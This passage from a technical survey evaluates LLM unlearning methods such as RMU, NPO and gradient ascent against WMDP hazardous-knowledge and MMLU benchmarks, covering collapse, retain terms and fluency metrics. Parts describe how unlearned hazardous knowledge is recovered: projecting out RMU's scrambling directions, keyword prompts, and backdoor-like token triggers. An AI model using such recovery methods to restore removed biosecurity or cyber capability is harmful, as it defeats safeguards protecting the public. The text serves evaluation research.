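$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RMU}}=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim S}\left[\frac{1}{L_x}\sum_{t\in x}\lVert h_\theta(t)-c\,u\rVert^2\right]+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\text{retain}}}\left[\frac{1}{L_x}\sum_{t\in x}\lVert h_\theta(t)-h_0(t)\rVert^2\right],$$

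where $L_x$ is the number of tokens in text $x$. The vector $u$ has length 1 and points in a random direction, which stays fixed throughout training. The number $c$ sets how large the target activation is.

The first term pushes the activations on hazardous text towards $c\,u$. The second, weighted by $\alpha$, keeps the activations on ordinary text near their original values. For Zephyr-7B, Li and colleagues took the activations from layer 7, set $c=6.5$ and $\alpha=1200$, and changed only layers 5 to 7.

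Both terms are squared distances with a minimum of zero, so RMU has somewhere to stop. The harm it does on hazardous text is deliberate. Shkabrii and colleagues split the first term into two parts. With $\bar h$ for the average activation over $m$ tokens,

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\lVert h_j-c\,u\rVert^2=\lVert\bar h-c\,u\rVert^2+\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\lVert h_j-\bar h\rVert^2 .$$

The first part moves the average activation to the target, and the second pulls all the activations together. If the activations become identical, the later layers receive the same input for every token. In the example of the invented author, the model would then have to give the same answer to a question about the father and a question about the mother.

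*On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (2024) argues that the logits for the next token then become close to random, with low confidence, which leads to nonsensical or wrong answers. This is consistent with the RMU version of Zephyr-7B failing to reply with a letter on most biology questions.

An earlier version of RMU steered the model's activations on hazardous text towards those of a novice in the subject. Li and colleagues later found that the direction didn't matter and that the method worked because it made the activations larger, so they replaced the novice direction with a random one and got the same performance. RMU therefore works by feeding the later layers input that they have trouble processing, rather than by giving the model a beginner's view of virology.

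### What the retain term does

The second term in the RMU loss is a retain term. Gradient ascent and NPO can have one too, usually the ordinary prediction loss on the retain set or a penalty for predictions that differ from the original model's. The retain term is needed because the forget term does nothing to preserve the model's other abilities.

Adding a retain term to gradient ascent doesn't guarantee stability, because the forget loss has no upper limit. If a change to the weights raises the forget loss by 10 and the weighted retain loss by 1, the training objective improves, and this can keep happening. In a small synthetic experiment that Zhang, Lin and colleagues ran for 2,000 steps, gradient ascent with a retain term kept drifting further from the retrained model on the retain set, while the distance levelled off for NPO with a retain term.

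They also varied the strength of the retain term in NPO from 0 to 5 while removing 10 per cent of the TOFU biographies. General ability improved across the whole range, but the match with the retrained model on the forget set improved only up to a strength of 2 and then got worse. They suggest that the retain term preserves sentence patterns while NPO removes particular facts, so the model writes fluent answers with the wrong details, as a model that had never read the biographies would. When the retain term is too strong, NPO has too little influence to remove the facts.

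Yin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Crossing the Margin Cliff*, found that the retain term often determines where forgetting stops. They applied fourteen methods to each of three sizes of Llama 3 and measured how much more probable the correct token was than the most probable alternative at the most uncertain point of each TOFU answer. In 41 of the 42 models, the correct token kept a larger advantage than in a model trained only on the retain set. For NPO and similar methods, they attribute this to the forget term weakening as a token becomes improbable, while the retain term keeps pushing the other way. About 44 per cent of the two-word sequences in the forget set also appear in the retain set, so protecting the retain set partly protects the forget set.

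The only exception, an 8-billion-parameter model trained with gradient ascent and a retain term, got past the point where the others stopped but lost its general abilities in the process. In a separate test by Yin and colleagues, gradient ascent without a retain term destroyed general abilities within tens of steps.

A retain set that closely resembles the forget set can preserve what the training is meant to remove, which is partly why Li and colleagues chose Wikipedia text for RMU. But then the loss doesn't cover the many topics between papers on dangerous viruses and general encyclopaedia articles. Which of those topics the model forgets depends on what the training happens to change.

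Unlearning can damage knowledge close to its target. In Yi-34B, activations on general biology papers stayed roughly normal even though those papers were not in the retain set, but scores on introductory virology fell to about chance. Li and colleagues recommend that future work use retain texts from the same subject, which could protect this adjacent knowledge.

### A collapsed model ignores its prompt

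Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models*, studied collapse by measuring how much each token of a prompt matters to the answer. They remove a token, run the model again and see how much less probable the answer becomes:

$$C(x_i,y)=\mathrm{LP}(x,y)-\mathrm{LP}(x\setminus\{x_i\},y).$$

Here $\mathrm{LP}(x,y)$ is the average log-probability of the tokens in answer $y$ given prompt $x$. A large positive score means that the model relied on that token. Computing the score requires no access to the model's internals. It was applied to six unlearning methods and three models with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

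After milder unlearning, the models tended to rely less on the words that had led them to the right answer. On questions about news articles, a model relied on much the same words as before in 70 per cent of cases where it still answered correctly, and in 35 per cent of cases where it had forgotten the answer. On WMDP's biology questions the figures were 24 and 18 per cent, a much smaller gap that Zhang, Qian and colleagues attribute to the multiple-choice format.

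When a model collapsed, it ignored the prompt and produced nonsense, such as a row of dots. This was traced to the unlearning loss penalising ordinary words. In a question about when someone was killed, only the name and "killed" concern the knowledge to be removed, but the loss also penalises "when", "did" and "get". The model then stops responding to these words, which it needs for other questions.

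A collapsed model scores at chance on WMDP if its output no longer depends on the prompt, because taking the most probable answer letter then gives the same letter for every question.

The evidence that a collapsed model ignores the prompt is stronger than the evidence for why it does, since ignoring the prompt is nearly what collapse means. Zhang, Qian and colleagues infer that penalising ordinary words is the cause, but endless growth of the loss could produce the same symptom by itself. A direct test would compare two models, one trained with the penalty on every token and the other with the penalty only on the tokens that carry the facts.

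They also showed that milder unlearning often leaves the knowledge in the model. Adding a sentence such as "Your answer should focus on" followed by keywords from the question brought back 54 per cent of the forgotten answers on WMDP, averaged over the six methods, and 63 per cent for RMU. These figures may be inflated, because the researchers tried many combinations of keywords for each question. If one correct answer was enough to count as recovery, guessing would help a great deal on a four-choice test. The news questions aren't multiple-choice, so the average recovery of 51 per cent there is better evidence.

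As training continued, NPO with a penalty for changing the model's predictions on the retain set went from leaving the knowledge recoverable to making the model produce nonsense. RMU was less prone to collapse, but longer training did little to make the knowledge harder to recover.

### Is RMU removal, suppression or local damage?

RMU scrambles a model's activations on one subject and leaves most of the model working. An informal 2024 experiment tested whether the scrambling could be removed from the published RMU version of Zephyr-7B without further training.

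The experimenters ran hazardous prompts through the original and the RMU model and compared activations. The two were similar up to the layer that RMU had targeted. There, the RMU model's activations suddenly became much larger and pointed elsewhere. The average difference between the two models gave an estimate of the direction that RMU had added, one for biology and one for cybersecurity. The experimenters then blocked both directions by subtracting from every activation $h$ its component along each one,

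$$h' = h-(h\cdot\hat u)\,\hat u ,$$

where $\hat u$ is the estimated direction with length 1.

When experimenters blocked two directions in a model that had been unlearned with RMU, it started writing coherent sentences about the hazardous subjects again. It also recovered about 71 per cent of the accuracy it had lost on WMDP biology and 45 per cent of what it had lost on cybersecurity. The experimenters concluded that much of RMU's effect is shallow, but that a substantial part is deeper.

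With Li and colleagues' scores, a 71 per cent recovery would raise the model's biology accuracy from 31 to about 54 per cent. Some of that gain may not come from hazardous knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models scored about 40 per cent, so a model that can read the questions again should score about that much without remembering any virology. The rise from about 40 to 54 per cent is harder to explain without retained knowledge. It is about 60 per cent of the original model's lead over the filtered models, but this is a rough figure because the models differ.

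That part of RMU's effect was therefore suppression. The loss analysis in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) is consistent with this. In that analysis, RMU's updates act largely along the dominant directions of the activations, where changes should be easy to reverse.

It is less clear whether the accuracy that didn't come back reflects knowledge that was removed or knowledge that was still hidden. RMU changes what certain neurons write into the activations but not what makes them fire. The experimenters suggested that neurons which used to supply facts about viruses now supply the scrambling vector instead. Losing those facts would be a kind of removal, but a preliminary check was inconclusive. The estimated direction of the scrambling vector might also have been slightly wrong, leaving some scrambling that still hid knowledge.

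RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning) suppresses hazardous answers through what can fairly be called local damage. On hazardous prompts, the model loses the ability to write a sentence or choose a letter on a multiple-choice question, though neither ability is hazardous knowledge. A model that had never been trained on virology would write a fluent but wrong answer.

The damage can also spread beyond the forgotten material. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (Dang, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) reports that unlearned models can misbehave when a single token from the forget set appears in a harmless question. The paper compares this to a backdoor, a hidden trigger that an attacker plants in a model during training. Unlearning creates the trigger by accident, because the forget term ties the tokens of the forget texts to the scrambled state. The retain term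 counteracts this by training the model to behave normally on other text. Adding small random noise to the activations on retain texts during training strengthened the retain term's effect and made the models less sensitive to stray forget tokens, while preserving both the forgetting and the retained performance.

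## Retained capability as a requirement

Most reports give a model's MMLU accuracy alongside its WMDP accuracy so that readers can see whether it lost only the hazardous knowledge. Li and colleagues used this comparison on Zephyr-7B to test RMU against LLMU, SCRUB and SSD (Selective Synaptic Dampening). LLMU builds on gradient ascent. SCRUB trains a copy of the model to match the original's outputs on retain texts but diverge from them on forget texts. SSD finds the weights that matter more for the forget set than for the retain set and shrinks them.

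| Zephyr-7B | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 63.7 | 44.0 | 58.1 |
| LLMU | 59.5 | 39.5 | 44.7 |
| SCRUB | 43.8 | 39.3 | 51.2 |
| SSD | 50.2 | 35.0 | 40.7 |
| RMU | 31.2 | 28.2 | 57.1 |

SSD took 13.5 points off the biology score but 17.4 off MMLU, so it damaged general knowledge more than the knowledge it was supposed to remove. Without the MMLU column, it would look like a modest success. LLMU did worse still, taking 4 points off biology and 13 off MMLU. Only RMU cut the WMDP scores deeply while leaving MMLU nearly unchanged.

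The comparison is a little unfair to the other methods. SCRUB and SSD come from image classification, and Li and colleagues suggest that SCRUB may have done badly because it needs most of the relevant training data, which was not available.

### Collapse on both tests

Two papers include models that fell to chance on both WMDP and MMLU. The clearest case is the gradient ascent baseline in *DUET* (Zhong, Yang and Zhu, 2026). *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports almost the same result. Both papers used Zephyr-7B.

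| Source | Model | WMDP biology | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues | Untouched | 63.70 | 58.12 |
| | Gradient ascent | 24.65 | 25.25 |
| | FLAT | 25.61 | 27.16 |
| | RMU without a retain set | 25.84 | 25.50 |
| | RMU with a retain set | 31.89 | 57.18 |
| Wang and colleagues | Untouched | 64.49 | 60.78 |
| | Gradient ascent | 24.74 | 24.31 |
| | Gradient ascent with a retain term | 24.67 | 27.10 |
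| | RMU | 40.85 | 42.40 |

FLAT trains the model away from the forget answers and towards a template refusal, without any retain data. Ranking Zhong and colleagues' models from lowest to highest WMDP accuracy puts gradient ascent first, and RMU without a retain set ahead of RMU with one. Ranking them by MMLU score reverses that order. Wang and colleagues conclude from their own results that low WMDP accuracy alone is not enough evidence of selective forgetting.

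Gradient ascent doesn't always destroy the model. When Zhong and colleagues used it to unlearn cybersecurity knowledge, the model still scored 48.79 per cent on MMLU and 33.77 per cent on the WMDP questions. When they added a penalty for drifting from the original model on the retain set, biology accuracy returned to 62.77 per cent, so the method went from destroying the model to having almost no effect on it.

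The RMU rows also differ. Zhong and colleagues roughly reproduced the original result, while Wang and colleagues' model lost much more general knowledge and forgot much less biology. Part of the gap may come from what Wang and colleagues counted as MMLU, because they describe their average as focusing on topics close to biosecurity and cybersecurity. In Li and colleagues' data, RMU lowers the average on the four closest subjects from 58.9 to 45.8 per cent. The choice of subjects wouldn't explain the higher WMDP score, so the two groups probably also used different settings. A baseline in someone else's paper is therefore weak evidence of how good a method can be.

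### Combining the two scores

Researchers who want to rank methods need some rule for turning two numbers into one, and the rule decides how a broken model fares.

The simplest rule is to accept a method only if it lowers MMLU by no more than a fixed amount, then compare the accepted methods on WMDP. In Li and colleagues' table, only RMU meets a limit of 5 points, while a limit of 7 also admits SCRUB, which loses 6.9. The limit is arbitrary, but it ensures that no amount of forgetting can make up for a badly damaged model. The loss must be measured from the original model's score, because a fixed minimum of 50 per cent would allow Yi-34B, which starts at 72.6, to lose more than 22 points.

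The other two rules start by putting both losses on the same scale. Let $w_0$ and $w$ be WMDP accuracy before and after unlearning, and $m_0$ and $m$ the same for MMLU, all in per cent. The share of above-chance accuracy that the model lost on each test is

$$F=\frac{w_0-w}{w_0-25},\qquad L=\frac{m_0-m}{m_0-25}.$$

A good method has $F$ near 1 and $L$ near 0. The harmonic mean of $F$ and the retained share $1-L$ is

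$$H=\frac{2F(1-L)}{F+(1-L)},$$

which is close to zero whenever either part is. The normalised difference is just $F-L$.

For RMU on biology, $F=(63.7-31.2)/(63.7-25)=0.84$ and $L=(58.1-57.1)/(58.1-25)=0.03$, so the difference is 0.81. A fully broken model scores 25 on both tests, so $F$ and $L$ are both 1 and the difference is 0.

| Zephyr-7B, biology | $F$ | $L$ | Harmonic mean | $F-L$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
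| Untouched | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fully broken | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Every ability halfway to chance | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| LLMU | 0.11 | 0.40 | 0.18 | −0.30 |
| SCRUB | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.62 | 0.31 |
| SSD | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.40 | −0.18 |
| RMU | 0.84 | 0.03 | 0.90 | 0.81 |

Both rules give zero to the untouched model and to the fully broken one, but they differ on partial damage. The harmonic mean gives 0.50 to a model that has lost half of everything, even though that model hasn't forgotten anything selectively, and it gives SSD 0.40. The normalised difference gives the half-broken model 0 and SSD a negative score, so it is better at telling forgetting from damage. In the 2026 tables, it gives gradient ascent 0.02 on Zhong and colleagues' data and −0.01 on Wang and colleagues'.

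A combined score of zero doesn't distinguish a method that did nothing from one that destroyed the model, so $F$ and $L$ need to be reported with it. The combined score also depends on which test score is taken to represent ignorance. If we replace 25 in the formula for $F$ with 40, the percentage that O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models scored, a fully broken model appears to lose 163 per cent of its knowledge and gets 0.63 instead of zero. Capping $F$ at 1 fixes this.

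Skipping the normalisation causes a similar problem. Zhong and colleagues add up the changes in raw points, counting falls on forget tests as gains and falls on retain tests as losses, and call the total the performance shift. In their biology figures, the collapsed gradient-ascent model fell 39.05 points on WMDP, the forget test, and 32.87 on MMLU, the retain test. It would therefore score +6.18, beating the untouched model's 0, only because Zephyr-7B started further above chance on WMDP than on MMLU and had more points to lose there.

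The same thing appears in their results for forgetting the Harry Potter books. One gradient-ascent model's MMLU accuracy fell from 61.46 to 36.45 per cent, a loss of more than two thirds of its above-chance accuracy. Its performance shift was still +38.62, the third best of the twelve unlearned models listed.

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, use a combined score that looks like the normalised difference but isn't quite. They unlearned biology from Llama-3-8B-Instruct with eight methods and scored each model by

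$$\frac{(w_0-w)-(u_0-u)}{w_0-w_{\text{rand}}},$$

where $w_{\text{rand}}$ is the chance score and $u$ is a utility average: one quarter MMLU, one quarter AGIEval (another multiple-choice exam benchmark) and one half MT-Bench. Everything is on a scale from 0 to 1. The formula divides both losses by the above-chance range of WMDP, whereas the normalised difference divides each loss by the range of its own test.

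In this case it makes little difference. The original model scores 0.70 on WMDP and about 0.65 on utility. Suppose that a broken model falls to 0.25 on both multiple-choice tests and gets the lowest mark on MT-Bench, which is 0.1 on this scale. Its utility is then 0.175, which is 0.4775 below the original's, and its score is $(0.45-0.4775)/0.45=-0.06$. But this result depends on the original model's scores. If the original had scored 0.50 on MT-Bench instead of 0.78, the same broken model would have scored 0.25.

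The MT-Bench half of the score does, however, detect damage that MMLU misses. One of Che and colleagues' models, trained by gradient ascent with a retain term, scored 25 per cent on WMDP and 52 per cent on MMLU. Its normalised difference would be a respectable 0.69, but it gets only 0.17 on their score because it could barely write.

### WMDP scores rise with general ability

An unlearning method that only makes a model less capable should lower its WMDP score, because knowledge of hazardous biology increases with general capability, as other knowledge does. Among the original models in these papers, the more capable ones consistently have higher WMDP scores.

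| Model before unlearning | MMLU | WMDP biology | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-1.5B | 43.9 | 53.3 | Wang and colleagues |
| Zephyr-7B | 58.1 | 63.7 | Li and colleagues |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 64 | 70 | Che and colleagues |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 68.2 | 74.8 | Li and colleagues |
| Yi-34B | 72.6 | 75.3 | Li and colleagues |
| GPT-4 | 83.4 | 82.2 | Li and colleagues |

Six models scored by three groups are a small sample, but the order is the same in both columns. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren and colleagues compared safety benchmark scores with general capability across many language models and also found that WMDP scores track capability closely. They worried that developers could present ordinary capability gains as safety progress. With WMDP, the risk is instead that making a model generally worse could be mistaken for making it safer.

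A line through the MMLU and WMDP biology scores of Phi-1.5B and the untouched Zephyr-7B gives a rough estimate of how an ordinary model with a given MMLU score would do on biology. SSD left Zephyr-7B with 40.7 per cent on MMLU and 50.2 on WMDP biology. Extended to 40.7, the line predicts about 51, so there's no sign that SSD removed biology knowledge in particular. SCRUB's model scored 51.2 per cent on MMLU, for which the line predicts about 59 on biology. It scored 43.8, so SCRUB did have an effect specific to biology. A damaged model needn't resemble a small healthy one, but a fall in WMDP accuracy is stronger evidence of targeted forgetting when it's larger than general decline would predict.

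### What the average hides

An unlearning method can sharply lower a model's accuracy on a few of MMLU's 57 subjects without changing its average score much. RMU did this in all three models that Li and colleagues tested.

| Accuracy before and after RMU | Zephyr-7B | Yi-34B | Mixtral-8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of MMLU | 58.1 → 57.1 | 72.6 → 70.6 | 68.2 → 67.1 |
| College biology | 68.1 → 63.2 | 88.9 → 84.0 | 82.6 → 81.3 |
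| Virology | 52.4 → 25.9 | 57.2 → 22.3 | 50.0 → 34.3 |
| College computer science | 50.0 → 49.0 | 63.0 → 57.0 | 64.0 → 67.0 |
| Computer security | 65.0 → 45.0 | 84.0 → 46.0 | 80.0 → 58.0 |

Zephyr-7B lost 97 per cent of its above-chance accuracy in virology and half of it in computer security, while its overall MMLU score fell by one point. If MMLU weighted every subject equally, those two drops together would lower the overall score by 0.8 points. With the same weighting, a fall to chance in a subject of average difficulty would lower Zephyr-7B's score by about 0.6 points, so a floor that permits a 5-point drop would allow accuracy to fall to chance in eight subjects.

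Li and colleagues published these figures and took them as a sign that RMU unlearns too much. They also ran a smaller set of experiments on removing parts of MMLU. Removing law with RMU cut accuracy on the targeted subjects from 56.7 to 27.8 per cent, but it also cut accuracy on jurisprudence, which the model was supposed to keep, from 71.3 to 37.0. The full MMLU score fell only from 58.6 to 54.5, and some of that fall was intended because the full test includes the law questions. Removing physics or economics did much less harm to neighbouring subjects, so the spillover depends on the topic.

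MMLU's categories are also too coarse to detect the loss of knowledge very close to the target. In *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested a model that had to forget the Challenger disaster, using questions at graded distances from it. The nearest questions concern the shuttle itself, such as the year of its first flight. The original model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, answered 44 per cent of these correctly and 86 per cent of the general-knowledge questions. After RMU, it answered 84 per cent of the general questions correctly but none of the nearest ones. Peleg and colleagues' own method had a similar result in this experiment, with 87 per cent on the general questions and zero on the nearest. The scores on the nearest questions are all multiples of four, which suggests a set of only about 25, but a fall from 44 per cent to zero is too large to be noise.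 Ataee and Triantafillou's audit also tests for this kind of loss, treating adjacent material as a separate category.

### Questions that mix forget and retain content

The usual pair of tests also keeps hazardous and harmless content apart, since every WMDP question is about the forget topic and almost no MMLU question is. Real users don't separate their questions this way. In *LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress*, Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024) tried mixing the two kinds of content.

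Thaker and colleagues took MMLU questions and replaced one randomly chosen wrong option with "SARS-CoV-2", a term that appears often in the biology forget set. They dropped questions containing "NOT" or "EXCEPT", where the new option might have been correct. The altered questions would be no harder, and perhaps easier, for a student who knew the subject. The original Zephyr-7B generally did improve on them, but the RMU model's accuracy across MMLU dropped by 28 per cent, presumably meaning percentage points, since the paper describes the result as near random.

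A model that seems to have kept its general knowledge can lose access to it because of one phrase in a wrong answer. This fits the accidental trigger that Dang and colleagues described. A version of RMU with extra training against attacks did worse, scoring below chance in every category. Random guessing wouldn't produce that result, so the model may have tended to choose the planted option, though the reported scores aren't enough to confirm it.

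Peleg and colleagues found a similar failure when they asked which letter is the first to appear twice in the word "Challenger". The original model got it right. The RMU model, which had been trained to forget the Challenger disaster, replied with the word "Answer" over and over.

Thaker and colleagues joined pairs of TOFU questions, one about an author to be forgotten and one about an author to be kept. A model retrained without the forgotten author makes up an answer about that author and answers the other question correctly. A model trained to prefer refusals refused to answer either question. In one example, Liu and colleagues' prompt-corrupting system treated the pair as harmless and answered both questions correctly, including the one it should have blocked. Gradient ascent was the most stable of the three methods, although it started from a lower score on the retain questions.

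Several of the same researchers later built BLUR (2025), a benchmark in which forget and retain content overlap, and reported that existing methods did considerably worse on it than on the usual tests, which separate the two. Ordinary users, not only adversaries, can write questions that mix the two, as when a student asking about the history of vaccination mentions a dangerous virus in passing.

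### When the two scores become the target

Li and colleagues searched over 36 combinations of settings for LLMU and 36 for SSD. For RMU, they varied the layer, the number of training batches and the weight on the retain term. They showed the results as WMDP and MMLU accuracy and described no separate questions for choosing the settings. Che and colleagues saved eight checkpoints per method, chose the one with the highest combined score, and reported its results on the same tests used to compute that score.

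Picking the best of 36 noisy results makes the winner look better than it is, but not by much. The standard error is a little over one point, and the highest of 36 independent draws would typically be about two standard errors above the average. The larger problem is that the selection ignores everything outside WMDP and MMLU. Among settings with similar WMDP accuracy, the rule picks the one with the least damage as measured by MMLU. That setting could do the least damage overall, or it could do its damage on virology, mixed questions or writing.

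Some methods fit the tests far more directly. Thaker and colleagues examined the classifier in the first version of Liu and colleagues' paper and found that the paper's near-perfect pair of scores came partly from the wording of the test. A line before each question names its subject. Many MMLU subjects have "college" in their names and no WMDP subject does, and the classifier had learned to use that word to tell the two apart. When Thaker and colleagues removed the line, the classifier sorted only 37 per cent of the questions correctly, which is worse than tossing a coin.

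They also built deliberately crude solutions. On TOFU, a filter that detects the full names of the forgotten authors and returns a refusal gets an almost perfect result. For WMDP, they trained a simple classifier on half of the test questions and used it to block the rest. On the unseen half, it reduced biology accuracy to 31.7 per cent, close to RMU's 31.2, and it left virology at 49.4 per cent, while RMU had cut it to 25.9. On these scores alone, the classifier protects adjacent knowledge better than RMU, although it removes nothing from the model.

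These habits matter because much of the field depends on such tests. Thaker and colleagues counted 72 unlearning papers from 2024 in a public list and found that 82 per cent evaluated their methods on separate forget and retain questions. Li and colleagues had warned that testing on WMDP alone "may yield a false sense of model safety", but Thaker and colleagues found several papers that did so. Researchers could choose settings on one set of questions and report results on another. It would also help to include some retain questions that nobody used in development, especially mixed ones and ones from adjacent subjects.

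### Whether some loss is an acceptable price

Not everyone would count the fall in virology as a failure. A model that can't answer introductory questions about viruses is presumably less help to someone who wants to build a biological weapon, and a developer might think that worth the inconvenience to students. Li and colleagues acknowledge that unlearning reduces a model's capabilities, and they argue that the harm varies by field. In biology, they think a model can lose mainly offensive knowledge, such as the history of weapons programmes, with little harm to defensive work. In cybersecurity, the same facts often serve attackers and defenders, so they expect more harm.

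To address that cost, they propose offering two models. Ordinary users would get the unlearned model, while virologists, security professionals and other approved users would get the original. The developer would have to verify who the approved users are and what they intend. This is reasonable for a company that serves its model over the internet, but it doesn't help when the developer publishes the weights.

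The strength of the defence depends largely on how useful the lost knowledge was to an attacker. If the virology questions in MMLU cover material from any undergraduate textbook, a determined person can look it up, and removing it adds little safety while making the model less useful to everyone else. If a novice needs a tutor to apply the textbook material in a laboratory, removing it might matter more. WMDP and MMLU can't settle this because they measure a model's knowledge, not how much the model helps anyone.

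Some of the loss also looks avoidable, because part of it came from a poor retain set. Peleg and colleagues applied the same methods again with data that more carefully separated what the model should forget from what it should keep. The new retain questions covered the shuttle, similar events and unrelated uses of the same words. For gradient ascent with a retain term, average accuracy on all the retain questions rose from 23.8 to 45.2 per cent, against 51.1 for the untouched model, and the model also forgot more of the target facts.

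A developer who accepts some loss can list, before running the experiment, which subjects' scores may drop and by how much. For RMU, the list would have included virology and computer security, and the report would give those scores separately from the rest of MMLU. Without such a list, a developer can claim afterwards that any damage near the target was deliberate. The list would not excuse failures on mixed questions, where a model gets a history or mathematics question wrong because one of the options names a virus.

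## Fluency checks and what they catch

A model needs only one token to answer a multiple-choice question, but hundreds to explain something to a person. Each new token depends on everything the model has written so far, so an early slip makes later ones more likely. Small faults would add up even if they were independent. If a damaged model had a 1 per cent chance of going wrong at each token, it would finish a 300-token answer without an error only about 5 per cent of the time, since $0.99^{300}\approx 0.05$.

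The usual scoring of MMLU can also let a damaged model keep much of its score when it can no longer write a sentence. Whichever of the answer letters the model rates most likely counts as its answer, so it gets credit for the right letter even if it would have written something else. During the test, the model reads only clean, human-written text, never its own broken output.

### Good MMLU scores from models that can't write

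Li, Pan and colleagues, who built WMDP, report an extreme case in their comparison on Zephyr-7B. The LLMU model kept about 60 per cent of the original's above-chance accuracy on MMLU but averaged 1.00 on MT-Bench, so practically every answer got the lowest possible mark.

Dou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Avoiding Copyright Infringement via Large Language Model Unlearning*, recorded when this kind of failure begins. They trained two chat models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on ten old books, then made them unlearn the books one at a time, as a company might if authors' removal requests arrived over several months. They ran MMLU and MT-Bench after each book. One of their methods, gradient difference, combines gradient ascent on the book with a retain term based on other books.

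| Model and method | Books unlearned | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, before unlearning | 0 | 66.2 | 8.18 |
| Llama, gradient difference | 4 | 65.8 | 8.03 |
| | 5 | 64.0 | 4.94 |
| | 10 | 60.8 | 4.48 |
| Llama, gradient ascent | 10 | 20.0 | 7.43 |
| Mistral, before unlearning | 0 | 60.7 | 7.46 |
| Mistral, gradient difference | 4 | 60.4 | 7.24 |
| | 5 | 60.6 | 2.84 |
| | 6 | 60.7 | 2.68 |

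Unlearning the fifth book lowered Llama's MT-Bench score by about 3 points and its MMLU score by less than 2 percentage points. The difference was clearer in Mistral, whose MMLU score after unlearning six books was the same as before any unlearning, while its MT-Bench score had dropped by almost two thirds. When it continued passages from books it was supposed to keep, its ROUGE-1 score (the share of words in common with the real text) had fallen from 0.25 to 0.05.

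Gradient ascent on Llama had the opposite effect. The model scored below chance on MMLU, but the judge still rated its conversation 7.43 on MT-Bench. MT-Bench includes reasoning and coding questions, so a model that had lost all its knowledge should not do so well. Perhaps gradient ascent mainly damaged the model's ability to answer multiple-choice questions, though these two scores aren't enough to tell. The tests are not interchangeable, since a model can fail one and do well on the other.

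Dou and colleagues don't report repeated runs of MT-Bench, but some of their baselines give a rough idea of how much scores vary when a model is undamaged. These baselines leave the weights alone and change only the system prompt or the way the model picks its next token. Llama scored between 7.96 and 8.33 on them, and Mistral between 7.14 and 7.46. That spread reflects both chance and any real effect of the prompts, but it suggests that a difference of 0.3 or 0.4 is no evidence of damage. One Llama model scored 8.39 after unlearning three books, which is higher than the original. The falls at the fifth book are about eight times the spread for Llama and fourteen times for Mistral.

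### Four fluency checks and how to fool them

Graded conversation, as in MT-Bench, is the most demanding of the common checks because the model has to write whole answers. But its questions are general, so a model that produces gibberish only when a virus comes up can score as well as an intact one. The average score can also hide a local failure. If a model that usually scores 8 dropped to 1 in one of the eight categories, its overall score would fall by only 0.9.

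Perplexity is cheaper. The evaluator gives the unlearned model's text to a second language model, here called the scoring model, and measures how predictable the scoring model finds it. For a text of $n$ tokens $a_1,\dots,a_n$,

$$\mathrm{PPL}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p_{\text{score}}(a_t\mid a_1,\dots,a_{t-1})\right).$$

If the scoring model gives each token a probability of one in ten, the perplexity is 10. Lower is supposed to mean more fluent.

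Perplexity fails to catch repetition. If a model writes the same word 200 times, the scoring model might give each of the first five a probability of 0.001 and, once the repetition is predictable, each of the other 195 a probability of 0.99. The perplexity would then be about 1.2, far better than any sensible paragraph would get.

*Large Language Model Unlearning* (Yao, Xu and Liu, 2023), one of the first papers on unlearning in language models, marks a model's fluency as not meaningful, instead of giving a number, when more than 80 per cent of its output is one repeated character. It also reports diversity, the share of distinct tokens in a text, which falls towards zero as the text becomes more repetitive. Li, Pan and colleagues later tested the paper's method under the name LLMU.

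Diversity fails in the opposite way, because a random string of tokens scores close to 1. Yao and colleagues describe their unlearned models' replies to harmful prompts as mostly blank space or nonsensical strings, yet Llama 2's diversity score rose from 0.36 to 0.95 after gradient ascent.

Neither the fluency score nor the diversity score shows whether a reply is relevant to the question, because the scoring model isn't given the prompt. One version of the method combined gradient ascent with training the model to answer harmful prompts with replies taken from unrelated questions. On OPT-1.3B, a small open model, that version had a fluency score of 1.51, compared with 2.66 for the original. Lower is better, so the unlearned model counted as more fluent, and its diversity was also slightly higher.

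A third check divides the perplexity of the unlearned model's text by that of the original model's text on the same prompts:

$$R=\frac{\mathrm{PPL}(\text{text from the unlearned model})}{\mathrm{PPL}(\text{text from the original model})}.$$

A ratio near 1 should mean that fluency hasn't changed. The ratio is useful because perplexity depends heavily on the prompts and the scoring model, so a perplexity of 12 is hard to interpret on its own. But the ratio, like perplexity itself, can make repetitive text look fluent. For the OPT-1.3B model, it would be about 0.3 if the published figures are logarithms of perplexity. They probably are, since some are below 1 and perplexity can't be.

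Averaging perplexity across replies makes broken output harder to detect. Suppose the original model's replies have a perplexity of 10, and a broken model answers half the prompts with one repeated word (perplexity 1.2) and the other half with random strings (perplexity 20). The broken model's average is 10.6, so its ratio to the original is 1.06, close to the 1 that an undamaged model would get. Evaluators who use the ratio should treat very low values as a warning too, and should look at the spread across replies.

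The fourth check is a gibberish classifier, a small model trained to tell clean text from nonsense. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (Turani, Parraga and colleagues, 2026) used one on answers to TOFU's forget questions. The score is the average probability that the classifier gives to "clean", so 1 is best. A decent classifier should catch repetitive text, but it will give high scores to well-formed answers that are irrelevant. A model that answered every question with the same polite sentence would probably score near 1.

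### Nonsense that counts as forgetting

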